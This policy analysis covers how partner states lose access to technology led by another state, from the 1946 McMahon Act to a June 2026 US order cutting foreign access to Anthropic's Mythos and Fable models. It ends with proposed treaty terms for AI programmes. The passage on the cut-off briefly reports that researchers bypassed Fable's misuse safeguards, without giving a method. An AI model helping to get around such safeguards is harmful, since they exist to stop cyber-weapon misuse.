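Germany can still compare GCAP's terms with its alternatives before it pays anything. A state that has already joined a programme also risks losing access that the lead state has granted. Turkey lost its F-35s only after repeated warnings, so two other cases are more worrying for a partner that meets its obligations. The United States stopped sharing nuclear technology with Britain in 1946, after the two countries had worked together on the atomic bomb. In June 2026, it barred all foreign nationals from two American AI models without warning.

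### What the Quebec Agreement promised

Britain initially led the United States in atomic bomb research. In 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and the government passed their report to Washington. The American programme soon outgrew the British one, and in January 1943 American officials cut the exchange back to information that Britain could use during the war. Prime Minister Winston Churchill pressed President Franklin Roosevelt to restore the exchange. On 19 August they signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which refers to the project by its British code name, Tube Alloys.

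| Subject | What the two leaders agreed | Effect on Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | Never against each other, and against others only with mutual consent | A veto over American use |
| Third-party transfer | Only by mutual consent | Could not share the work with France, for example |
| Post-war commercial rights | The president would set the terms | No rights of its own |
| Scientific research | "Full and effective interchange" between people working on the same part of the field | Good access where Britain had its own scientists |
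| Large plants | Ad hoc arrangements, approved by a joint committee | No standing right to reactor or factory designs |

The consent clauses made Britain an equal on use and secrecy, but its access to technology was much weaker. It had the least claim to plant designs, which it would need most if it wanted to make its own nuclear material after the war. Churchill also gave up any commercial interest beyond what the president considered fair. The joint committee, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would settle questions of interpretation, so Britain could not get a ruling that the Americans opposed.

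The agreement had no withdrawal clause. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill added a note, published as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), which extended full collaboration beyond the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Under its terms, neither country could withdraw on its own. This was a stronger promise than the 180 days' notice in the 2009 soldier-equipment memorandum, but it lasted less than two years.

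### How Britain lost access

Atomic exchange between the United States and Britain shrank before Congress banned it. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Britain then asked for help with its planned plutonium reactors. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the early 1950s, American officials doubted that they should help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, where publicity might disrupt talks on international control of the bomb.

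Prime Minister Clement Attlee protested that Britain had given up its atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to help in restarting it. President Harry Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed the 1945 memorandum. The Quebec Agreement gave his reading some support, since it used a similar phrase for research and left plants to ad hoc arrangements, but the memorandum applied the phrase to the whole field of atomic energy. This is a clear case of hold-up, because Britain had weakened its outside option by joining and its partner then offered it less.

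On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It barred officials from sharing most nuclear information with any foreign country, including Britain.

Roosevelt's promise could not prevent this because he had made it on his own authority, without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty or asking Congress to write it into law. In American courts a later statute overrides an earlier executive agreement, so officials had to obey the act. Britain could accuse the United States of breaking its word, but it had no tribunal to hear the complaint.

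A treaty would not have fully protected Britain either, because a later statute also overrides a treaty in American courts. But the Senate would have had to debate it, and Congress would have known in 1946 that it was breaking a commitment. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement at the time. Britain did not publish the text until 1954, according to the treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that he would have acted differently if he had seen it.

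### Espionage as a justification

Congress had some reason to distrust Britain's security. In September 1945 a Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa defected with papers that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Canada. News of the spy ring broke in February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, and helped the members who wanted strict controls. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed far more valuable secrets from the Los Alamos laboratory, did not confess until January 1950, too late to affect the 1946 act, but his case damaged later attempts to restore the exchange.

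These cases were a better reason to vet British scientists more strictly than to end the exchange. Americans such as Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also spied at Los Alamos, and excluding Britain would not have stopped them or recovered what the Soviet Union already had. Arneson, who was briefing colleagues on this history, names three factors that changed the relationship after the war: Britain's own production programme, the hope of international control and the coming American legislation. He does not mention spies. Espionage probably made the act stricter, but the executive had already refused to share reactor designs for other reasons.

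### How Britain regained access

Uranium was the one thing Britain had that the United States needed. Under a July 1946 arrangement the two countries split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947. Arneson lists five American objectives, four of which concerned uranium and one of which was to tidy up the wartime agreements.

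The settlement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the available ore and replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's veto over the bomb's use. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. The United States could use the ore at once and would decide how much information to share, and Arneson concedes that it applied the exchange more restrictively than Britain wanted.

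Meanwhile, Britain built a bomb alone. A small group of ministers made the decision in secret in January 1947, and Britain tested the bomb off Australia in October 1952. The McMahon Act contributed by weakening the case for relying on the United States, but Britain had announced its plutonium reactors before the act passed and would probably have wanted a bomb anyway. The act also made the work slower and more expensive. Britain could still use what its scientists had learned at Los Alamos, where William Penney, who led the bomb project, had worked.

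Congress loosened the McMahon Act slightly in 1954 and much further in July 1958. The 1958 amendment allowed officials to share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August, 12 years after the McMahon Act became law.

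British progress only partly explains the timing. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, which gave the United States a stronger reason to pool research with its allies. Still, the law made progress a condition, so an ally that had trusted the United States without building anything itself would have received nothing. This is an argument for partners today to keep some capacity of their own, even while their access seems secure.

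The 1958 agreement also had better exit terms. For the first ten years, neither side could end the exchange of information on its own. After that, either could do so only at five-year intervals and with a year's notice. Each government could still withhold anything if it judged that sharing it would pose an unreasonable risk to its security. The exchange has nevertheless continued, probably because both sides had useful designs to trade and Congress had approved the arrangement beforehand.

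### The June 2026 cut-off

Claude Mythos is an AI model that finds software flaws unusually well. Its American developer, Anthropic, first gave it to selected organisations under a scheme, Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Early in June 2026 the company extended the scheme to fifteen partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse.

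Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few Glasswing partners |
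| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved for listed US organisations |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Most foreign partners still waiting |
| September | Unaffected | EU cybersecurity agency gains access |

More than 100 companies and institutions were on the June list, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). The department lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, but Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos 5 to foreign partners.

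The foreign governments and companies that lost access were customers. They had not designed the models, paid for a share of their development or signed a memorandum with the United States. They held no weights, so they could not run the models once the service stopped. Britain came closest to contributing, because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped check Fable's safeguards before release, but the order made no exception for Britain. The episode shows how easily a lead state can end access to a hosted model. It is weaker evidence of how a co-developer would react, since a customer has much less invested.

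### The security reason

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the US national security apparatus was hardened, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

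Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It reported that the method had exposed routine flaws, which less capable models could also find, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack. It then trained a filter that blocked the method in over 99 percent of cases. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, though it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

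The worry was reasonable at first, because a way around Fable's safeguards might have given the public Mythos's abilities. But nationality is a poor test of who will misuse a model. The order as written would have shut out Britain's cyber agency while leaving a criminal in Ohio with access. The order makes more sense as a way to give American defenders a head start, in which case it excluded allies deliberately.

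### Whether the order was legal

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main weaknesses in the letter. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied to every foreign national. It is also doubtful that a user who receives an answer from Fable has received an export. Regulators had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and a user of Fable never sees its weights or code. Commerce might reply that a rival can train its own model on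 a large number of Fable's answers, a process called distillation. But export law does not treat giving someone object code as releasing the source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal authority plausible, especially over the weights and over answers that would help someone build a cyber weapon. He doubts that this authority covers all remote use. He points out that the House passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, and that the bill would hardly have been needed if the law already covered it.

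These doubts did little to help foreign users. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and the company Legion Legaltech did not sue until 23 June, a week before the controls ended. The department did not consult other agencies through a formal review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, told Congress in July that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). A partner should therefore assume that an American court might eventually overturn such an order, but probably not in time to keep a service running.

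### How allies reacted

European politicians from several parties called for more control over their own AI. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's official for technology sovereignty, described the cut-off as "another wake-up call". Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

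Governments reacted more mildly. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that on 1 July an EU spokesman looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos. He added that meanwhile the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, another American company that Washington could restrict in the same way. The week before, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set controls but did not object to controls as such.

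An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments would use American systems where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has an interest in saying so because it sells an alternative, but the description fits what governments did. In the joining formula, the cut-off lowered p, the chance that access lasts, but did not raise o, because no ally had a model as good as Mythos. Customers in that position will complain and keep negotiating, much as the F-35 partners did.

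The longer-term effects could be larger. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the administration's programme for exporting American AI no longer seemed relevant to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, compares the episode to those leaks. Since the leaks, the EU's highest court has struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Yet Europe still depended heavily on American technology in 2026, so the earlier distrust seems to have changed its laws more than its purchases. Kerry also counts 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, but many must have begun before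 June, so they are weak evidence of the order's effect.

### Changes in access after June

In the letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to restrict the models again by reserving the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the licence requirements (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only. According to Techzine, the agency had been negotiating with Anthropic since late May over what its access would cover, so the American order explains only part of the delay.

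The US administration asked American developers not to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately comment. If the report is right, the access Britain had used to help make American models safer depended on an informal request that US officials could make or drop at any time.

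In November Commerce issued a rule on remote use of advanced chips, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The rule does not restrict allied use of American models. But Commerce had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The new rule departs from that advice, which may make it easier for Commerce to argue that it can also regulate remote use of models. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to several countries, including the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). In July Sharaf had asked for rules that partners help to write.

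### Comparing the protections

None of the usual protections covers every way of losing access, so a partner will probably need several.

| Protection | Helps against | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or treaty | A president's change of mind | Congress passes a new law, or the text has a broad security exception |
| Notice period | Sudden loss | The lead state can declare an emergency |
| Exemption for partners' nationals | Blanket rules on foreigners | The lead state is targeting that partner |
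| Copy held by the partner | Loss of a hosted service | The copy becomes outdated, or the partner lacks chips to run it |
| Compensation | Financial loss | Money cannot buy a substitute |
| Mutual dependence | A deliberate cut-off | The lead state can replace what the partner supplies |

Before spending much on the arrangement, a partner should ask Congress to approve it, as Congress did in 1958. For AI, a statute could bar Commerce from using "is informed" letters against named allied organisations unless the secretary first gave written reasons and consulted the ally's government. A president might still find another emergency power, but would have to defend using it against an ally that Congress had chosen to protect.

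#### Notice and compensation

Notice and compensation work best together. Suppose an allied ministry gets a benefit worth 2 a month from a model and needs six months to move to a substitute. If it loses the model overnight, it loses 12. With three months' notice it can start moving at once, so it loses only 6. The agreement could require six months' notice and make the lead state pay 2 for each month of notice it fails to give. The lead state could still withdraw access immediately in an emergency, but it would owe the ministry 12.

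The government that orders the cut-off should pay, because otherwise it could leave the developer to cover the cost. A sum like 12 will not deter a lead state that believes its security is at stake, so the payment mainly helps the partner recover. Access may return sooner than expected. Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, which would have cost the ministry only about 1.2, but nobody knew on 12 June how long the cut-off would last, so the ministry might sensibly have started moving to a substitute anyway.

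#### Exemptions for partners' nationals

The exemption in the 26 June letter covered the listed organisations "and their foreign national employees" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Oddly, a French engineer at a listed American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, but France's own cyber agency could not. An exemption for partners should name their ministries, laboratories and companies, and cover everyone those bodies have vetted.

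The developer would then need to know who its users are. Knowing this could have prevented the worldwide shutdown in June, but might also have made things worse for allies. If Anthropic could have sorted users by nationality, Americans would have kept both models, and the government would have faced less pressure at home to lift the order. Foreign partners waited longer than the American organisations did in the case of Mythos 5, which supports this suspicion. A partner should therefore agree to identity checks only once it has the exemption in writing.

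#### Copies held by partners

A partner depends least on the lead state's goodwill when it holds its own copy of the technology. Britain kept what its scientists had learned and tested a bomb six years after the McMahon Act. An ally with a copy of a model's weights could go on using the model after a cut-off, though it would soon fall behind newer ones. The ally would also need chips, and the November rule shows that Washington can restrict those separately. Lead states will be reluctant to hand over weights for the same reason that partners want them, so proposals for AI projects include split weights and shutdown switches.

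#### Mutual dependence

Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend that middle powers find a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Several allies may already have one. The German Marshall Fund points to the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which supply chips or the equipment to make them. Chips and chipmaking equipment are much harder to replace than the aircraft parts that Turkey made.

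Britain's experience with uranium shows that a partner also has to use such a position carefully. The ore led Washington to reopen negotiations in 1947, but Britain then released most of it for a vague promise. It could instead have released the ore in quarterly shipments, each due only after the United States had delivered an agreed set of reactor data. The Netherlands could similarly link the servicing of Dutch chipmaking machines in America to continued access to American models. Dutch companies would lose revenue if the government stopped the servicing, so Washington would probably believe the threat only as a response to a long and serious cut-off of model access.

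## Adapting the terms to AI models

A partner in an AI programme might receive anything from the ability to query a model over the internet to the means of training its own. The levels of access used for fighter programmes fit this range poorly. Having a finished jet does not enable a state to build another, whereas a state with a model's weights can make as many copies as its chips will run, even without knowing how the developer trained the model.

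### What an AI programme can share

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task, such as summarising naval reports. An instance is a running copy of a model. Sealed hardware is a computer that decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of its processor, so whoever houses the computer can use the model but not copy it.

| What the partner gets | What it gains | How fast the lead state can end it | What leaks if security fails |
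|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Answers from the newest model, with no machines to buy | At once | The partner's questions, and answers that a rival could train on |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | A model suited to its own tasks | At once, including the adapted version | The partner's training data as well |
| An instance on partner soil, run by the developer | Its data stay in the country | Within minutes, if the developer can log in remotely | The weights, if an intruder or insider copies them |
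| Weights in sealed hardware | Use without the developer's staff | When the current permission to run expires | The weights, if someone breaks the seal |
| Weights outright | Freedom to run, study and adapt the model | Never, though it can withhold the next version | The whole current model |
| Training code and methods | The ability to make its own models, given data and chips | Never, for anything already delivered | The recipe for this model and perhaps its successors |
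| Joint training | Experience of what works and what fails | New work stops at once, but staff keep what they learned | Potentially everything above |

Who controls the servers matters more than where they are. If American staff administer a server in Oslo, they can switch the model off from Virginia. Hosting the server in Norway then gives the country some privacy for its data but hardly any assurance of continued access to the model.

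Sealed hardware can offer a compromise if the model needs a digital permission to run, which the supplier has to renew. If each permission lasts 90 days and the supplier renews it on the last day, a partner that loses access has 45 days left on average, and at worst none. A ministry that needs six months to move to a substitute should ask for 12-month permissions renewed every six months, so that it always has at least six months left. Under those terms, the lead state gives up the power to stop the model quickly if it turns out to be dangerous. It also can't rely on the seal indefinitely, because researchers have broken several commercial designs of this kind and a partner would have the machine in its own building for years.

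Each extra site that holds a model's weights gives thieves another target. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to keep weights from well-resourced states without government help. If each of five independent sites had a 2 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be nearly 10 percent. A lead state could reduce the risk by sharing only an older model's weights, or by having several partners use one well-guarded site.

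Training code and methods are worth most to a partner that already has chips, data and engineers. In joint training, engineers also learn from failed runs, and they seldom write down what they learn. British scientists brought the same kind of knowledge home from Los Alamos, and Congress could not take it back by passing a law.

### What can flow back

| What flows back | What the lead state gains | How far the partner can stop it | What leaks if security fails |
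|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted models | The partner's improvement, ready to use | It can withhold later versions but not recall a copy | What the partner's forces can do, and perhaps some training data |
| Evaluation results | Faults and dangerous abilities to fix | At once, for new results | Weaknesses that attackers could use before the developer fixes them |
| Usage records | Real tasks for training the next model | Only by ending hosted use, unless the contract limits recording | What the partner's officials are working on |
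| Domain data, such as sonar recordings | Material it cannot buy | Only before training, since a trained model keeps what it learned | The partner's sensors, positions and targets |
| Methods from seconded staff | Techniques from the partner's laboratories | By recalling the staff, who cannot take back what they taught | Unpublished research |

Usage records can flow back to the developer even if the agreement has no flowback clause. A developer that hosts a model can see every request unless the contract or the system's design prevents it, so a partner might give up valuable material while it is still negotiating patent terms. The agreement should state what the developer may record, how long it may keep the records and whether it may train on them.

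A partner usually has the most to lose from handing over domain data. In the contribution formula, giving sonar recordings to a lead state whose firms also sell sonar would lower k, the share of the value that the partner keeps. The partner can often avoid this by fine-tuning the model at home and returning the test scores or the adapted model, but not the recordings. This requires at least an instance of the model on the partner's own soil, preferably one that the developer's staff cannot look into. A lead state that insists on hosting everything should therefore expect to receive less data.

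Evaluation results are probably the easiest item to exchange, because sharing them makes every member's copy safer and reveals little about how anyone builds models. Stanley-Lockman's 2021 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that testing was an important but underrepresented part of military AI cooperation. A drafter could make all evaluation results, including the developer's own, free to all members. Partners need the developer's results to judge what they have received.

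### A hard case: a small model trained on a large one

Suppose the United States, Britain and Australia jointly train a model that interprets underwater sound. Australia has it label a large set of public recordings, uses the labels to train a small model that fits on a drone, and then adds recordings from its own navy to the training data. Australia wants to sell the small model to Norway.

The labels are foreground information because the programme's model produced them. The naval recordings are background information because Australia made them outside the programme. Training blends the two, and nobody can identify and return only the weights that came from the labels. Under the "wholly or in part" wording of the 2009 soldier-equipment memorandum, the whole small model would need the other governments' consent, even if the labels had contributed almost nothing. The FS-X partners argued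 for years over similar wording.

Engineers can cheaply retrain a small model with one ingredient left out, a remedy that is not available for a fighter jet. The results below are invented.

| Training material | Submarines detected in a test |
|---|---|
| Neither labels nor naval recordings | 40% |
| Joint model's labels | 60% |
| Naval recordings | 75% |
| Both | 90% |

The labels add 20 points on their own and 15 if the recordings are already there, an average of 17.5. The recordings add 35 points on their own and 30 if the labels are already there, an average of 32.5. These averages, which game theorists call Shapley values, add up to the whole gain of 50 points, so the labels' share is 35 percent and the recordings' share is 65 percent.

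A referee could use these shares to set payments. Britain and the United States would get the small model for 65 percent of the normal licence fee, and the programme would take 35 percent of the royalty from Norway. However, the shares depend heavily on the test. Test recordings from Australian waters would favour the Australian data, so the referee should choose the recordings and keep them secret.

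The agreement needs a rule on who may sell as well as one on payment, because a model that gets only 5 percent of its performance from the programme could still reveal how well the allies can hear a particular submarine. The members should therefore judge a sale by what the buyer could learn from the model, preferably using a list of approved countries that they draw up beforehand. The agreement could also let Australia sell the version it trained without the joint labels without the others' consent. That version finds fewer submarines, but Australia could offer it to buyers if the others delay their consent to other sales.

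American export law might still apply to either version. Since 2024 an exemption has allowed most military technology to move among the three countries without individual American licences. The US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final rule on this exemption, confirms that articles made from American technical data or assistance exported under it remain subject to American re-export controls. Labels used to train a model to recognise submarines would probably count as technical data, so Australia would need American approval to sell the better version to Norway. It might also need approval for the weaker one if American engineers had helped to train it. The Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Comments on AUKUS Exemption* (2024) had urged the department to change its rules on derivative products, but the final rule kept the control. A partner that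 wants to export should record who worked on each version and what they used.

### How models differ from aircraft

Copying a model's weights transfers everything the model can do. Su Bin helped hackers steal F-35 files, but building the aircraft would still have taken factories, engines and years of practice. A thief with a model's weights needs only suitable chips. One partner's poor security can therefore deprive all the members of their advantage, and the lead state cannot limit the damage by withholding spare parts. The lead state has good reason to demand the same protection at every site that holds weights, and to inspect each site before delivering them.

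Hosted access can also stop immediately, as it did in June 2026, whereas a fighter jet without updates or parts keeps flying for months. A partner that relies on a hosted model should keep its own copies of its fine-tuning data, instructions and test sets. It can reuse these with another developer's model, though it would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

Models also become outdated within months. A rough measure of this is how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. Both estimates predate the leading models of 2026, so a drafter should treat them as a range.

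Suppose a partner signs a three-year agreement and receives the weights of the best closed model, but no later versions. If publicly downloadable models lag the best closed models by three months, the partner's model would be ahead of them for 8 percent of the term. If the lag is a year, it would be ahead for 33 percent. The right to later versions is therefore worth much more than the right to the current one.

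That right needs a careful definition, because a developer can give its next model a new name and call it a different product. The agreement could instead promise the partner any model that the lead state's own ministries receive for the same purpose, no more than 30 days after they receive it. Referees also have to settle disputes faster, because the 90 days suggested for an FS-X referee would use up an entire three-month lead. A referee for AI models might have two weeks.

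Specialised military models probably become outdated more slowly. A model that recognises submarines depends on recordings that few countries can make, and a better chatbot is no substitute for those recordings. For such models, the partner should worry more about who holds the data than about successor models.

### Submarine detection under AUKUS

The second pillar of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, covers shared work on advanced technology, including AI. In January 2024 C4ISRNET reported that the three countries were writing an algorithm for use on their P-8 patrol aircraft. It would process data from one another's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. Breaking Defense's *P-8 trilateral algorithm to hit field this year* (2024) put the P-8 fleets at 120 American, 12 Australian and nine British aircraft.

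The project involved sharing sonobuoy data, which are sensitive because they reveal what a country can hear, where it is listening and which submarines it is following. Together, Australia and Britain own only 15 percent of the aircraft, but they can contribute recordings from waters that the larger American fleet may cover less often.

The teams tested the software at a US Navy exercise in March 2025. It first ran live on an Australian P-8 in July, at Exercise Talisman Sabre, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). By then the teams had several algorithms and compared new versions. The software ran within the aircraft's own systems, so a crew would probably not lose it in flight if an ally withdrew a hosted service.

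A year later, Britain was still waiting to use the algorithms. In June, a British defence minister told Parliament in a answer to a question that the Royal Air Force planned to fly them "in the future" (Pollard, 2026, *Boeing P-8*). Meanwhile, Britain was receiving data and lessons from its partners' use of the algorithms. This flowback helps a member before it has the product, and it gives Britain a reason to stay. The original plan was to field the algorithm in 2024, so Britain at least is well behind schedule.

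The project's other AI results by late 2026 also came from trials. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes AI-enabled systems that helped disrupt a simulated amphibious landing in 2025, and a March 2026 experiment in England that exchanged sensor data in near real time. David Nockels, who leads the work for Australia, said in the department's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that much of what the partners do is classified, so the public list may understate their progress. But the Australian think tank ASPI's brief *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) warns that successful experiments do not by themselves get equipment to users. It proposes measuring the time between agreeing on a need and first fielding the equipment. By that measure, Britain had waited at least 29 months by June 2026.

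The partners are also building tools that will raise the question of derived models. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026) describes early versions of a shared "AI Toolbox" for training, retraining and exchanging models. The work falls under a 2024 arrangement. When a member of parliament asked in June for its full scope, Pollard listed joint development, greater resilience and the ability to work together in *AUKUS* (2026). He did not say who would own a model that one country retrained on its own data.

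Access to raw data may matter as much as ownership. The Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea not everyone will* raises the question of which countries will receive raw data from the partners' sensors and which will receive only a finished assessment. A navy that receives only the assessment can act on it, but lacks the data to retrain the model when a submarine's sound changes.

In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced a further partnership on military AI and autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership links a new British taskforce with the Pentagon's AI office and is too recent to have delivered much.

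### The AUKUS licence exemption

The American exemption took effect on 1 September 2024. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* limits it to transfers within the United States, Britain and Australia, between government bodies, registered American companies and approved British or Australian organisations. Transferring a military model to a server in Singapore would generally not qualify.

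The licence exemption has delivered more than the AI projects so far. By mid-2026 about 620 Australian organisations had registered, and they had exported over $460 million of goods and technology to Britain and the United States without licences, according to Nockels. Some of this trade would have happened anyway, with more paperwork. The exemption also leaves out government sales. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a State Department official's testimony that the "vast majority" of US-Australian defence trade goes through that process, which the department is not changing.

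Technologies on the State Department's excluded technologies list still need a licence. When the department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain, it found that the list would bar about 18 percent of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is quick for a shipment of parts but slow for a team that retrains a model every week.

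The list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, has no entry for AI as such, so whether software is excluded depends on the equipment it serves. One entry excludes part of a category that the Federal Register (2014) ties to hydrophones and other underwater sensors, together with directly related technical data. A company that wanted to share submarine-detection software might therefore still need a licence, although the governments may be able to exchange it under other authority. Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024) reported that the State Department had dropped an exclusion specific to source code, so companies can share the code for permitted items much more freely than the F-35 partners could get the code for their aircraft.

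Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project* reports that the three governments promised in May 2026 to shorten the list. That summer, Australia was still lobbying Congress for changes, mainly over missile technology. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* also identifies possible suspension from the arrangement as a political risk. A company that builds a joint product around the exemption should plan for that possibility.

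The exemption would not have protected Australia or Britain in June 2026. It covers military technology under State Department rules, but the Commerce Department used its own powers to restrict Anthropic's models. An ally that wants secure access to commercial frontier models needs a separate promise that binds the Commerce Department.

### US-Japanese research on uncrewed aircraft

Japan and the United States agreed in December 2023 to research AI for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside the next generation of fighters. FlightGlobal reported that the pact built on a December 2022 statement in which the United States backed Japan's work with Britain and Italy on the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Japan could therefore develop its fighter in GCAP without an American lead while working with American researchers on AI for the uncrewed aircraft.

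The announcement promised research and closer cooperation, not a product with a delivery date. It shows that Japan was willing to work with the United States again on selected technology despite its experience with the FS-X, but not that the two countries have put any AI into service.

If Japan used American AI in its drones and later wanted Britain and Italy, its GCAP partners, to fly the same drones, American re-export rules might apply to the software, and perhaps to anything the partners trained with it. Japan could reduce this risk by keeping the American software inside the drone and limiting the drone to exchanging agreed messages with the GCAP fighter. Britain and Italy could then connect their own drones to the fighter without American approval.

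## Setting terms in a US-led frontier AI project

The AUKUS teams share narrow military models. A joint project to build frontier AI would cost far more, and the United States would probably lead it because most of the leading developers are American. Three proposals describe how allies could take part. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, the body that ran the first global satellite network. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western companies, and compares it to the F-35 programme. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance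 Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting foreigners buy shares in the companies that build AGI.

| Question | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | Nine founding states, then other states and very large companies | The United States, democratic allies and companies | Anyone who can buy shares |
| What do they pay? | Capital in proportion to their equity | Money, chips, staff or energy, in stages | The price of the shares |
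| What may they use? | Hosted models that the organisation chooses to offer, and advanced chips | Hosted models, or perhaps weights under licence | Whatever the company sells them |
| What returns to the United States? | Money, staff and secure chip supplies | Much the same | Capital and tax revenue |
| Who can stop whom? | Washington can block any vote, and founders share shutdown switches | Washington decides, and partners can leave | Washington regulates, and large shareholders can vote |

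None of the three has a flowback clause like the one in the FS-X agreements. Forethought's draft treaty gives the organisation ownership of the results of its own work, but has no term on who would own a model that Japan adapted at home. A drafter would need to add one before any member handed over valuable data.

### What the original Intelsat gave its members

The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested capital, on which they earned a return, and paid for the satellite time they used. They also got free access to all inventions and technical data. Their companies won contracts in proportion to national investment, but only if they matched competitors on price and quality. Each member could also own and run its own ground stations, so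 it controlled one end of every link.

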